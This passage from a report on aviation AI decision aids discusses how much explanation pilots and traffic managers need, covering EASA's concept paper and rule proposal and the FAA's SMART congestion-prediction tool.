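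Two of the diversion experiments suggest that training may work better when it names the specific gaps in an aid's data. Pilots in NASA's 2014 desk study, whose manual said that the planner had no data on hospitals or repair facilities, generally allowed for these gaps. Pilots in Munich, who knew only that the aid used just the data in its table, often overlooked the traffic at Hanover. A specific warning saves pilots from having to work out what is missing. But neither experiment included pilots who had received no warning, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

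EASA is less clear about urgent situations. It says that users need concise explanations when time is critical, but also that there is "no need or benefit" from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. Both could be right for different deadlines, but EASA's guidance on timing doesn't specify any in seconds. A developer designing for a controller with two minutes could therefore cite EASA to support either a short explanation or none. Students with 12 seconds to choose a vehicle still benefited from a fuller display.

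EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with little trust may ask for more. That prediction is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to how much detail users need, because a pilot who trusts a faulty aid too much is the least likely to ask for its evidence and has the most to gain from seeing it.

Other parts of the concept paper depend less on the user suspecting a problem. EASA wants systems to warn users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to respond. It also wants the most collaborative systems to detect when a user is following a poor plan in a complex situation, propose a better one and make the reasons available. EASA argues that busy people can fixate on one solution. An aid that gives unprompted advice would help users who don't know they should ask, but it would also interrupt them when they are busiest, and sometimes the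 user's plan will be better.

None of this is binding yet. EASA's 2025 rule proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the proposal's main elements. EASA still has to issue a second proposal linking these general rules to existing aviation regulations.

### A planning tool with more time

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already uses an AI tool, SMART, whose users should have more time for explanations. It combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing to predict where the airspace will become congested. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the FAA introduced SMART around Washington, D.C. on September 21 and announced in November that it would expand the tool to all 22 of its en route control centres.

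Specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and SMART does not tell them how to do it.

A recommendation that passes through three groups of people can't depend on a response within seconds. The FAA says the tool helped reroute 180 flights in roughly its first 50 days, or fewer than four a day. That figure excludes recommendations that managers turned down, and bad weather could bring many at once. Local managers may also have other urgent work, and a new route is most useful before the aircraft takes off. But managers probably have minutes or longer for most decisions, so reading a few sentences of explanation should take up little of that time.

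The chain creates a different problem, because the people who examine the data don't make the final decision. If only the recommendation reaches the local manager, the manager never sees the explanation, however good the display in Washington is. The local manager may also be the first to know that some of the data are wrong. If two controllers have called in sick since the last staffing update, a manager who can see the staffing figure behind a recommendation could quickly catch the error.
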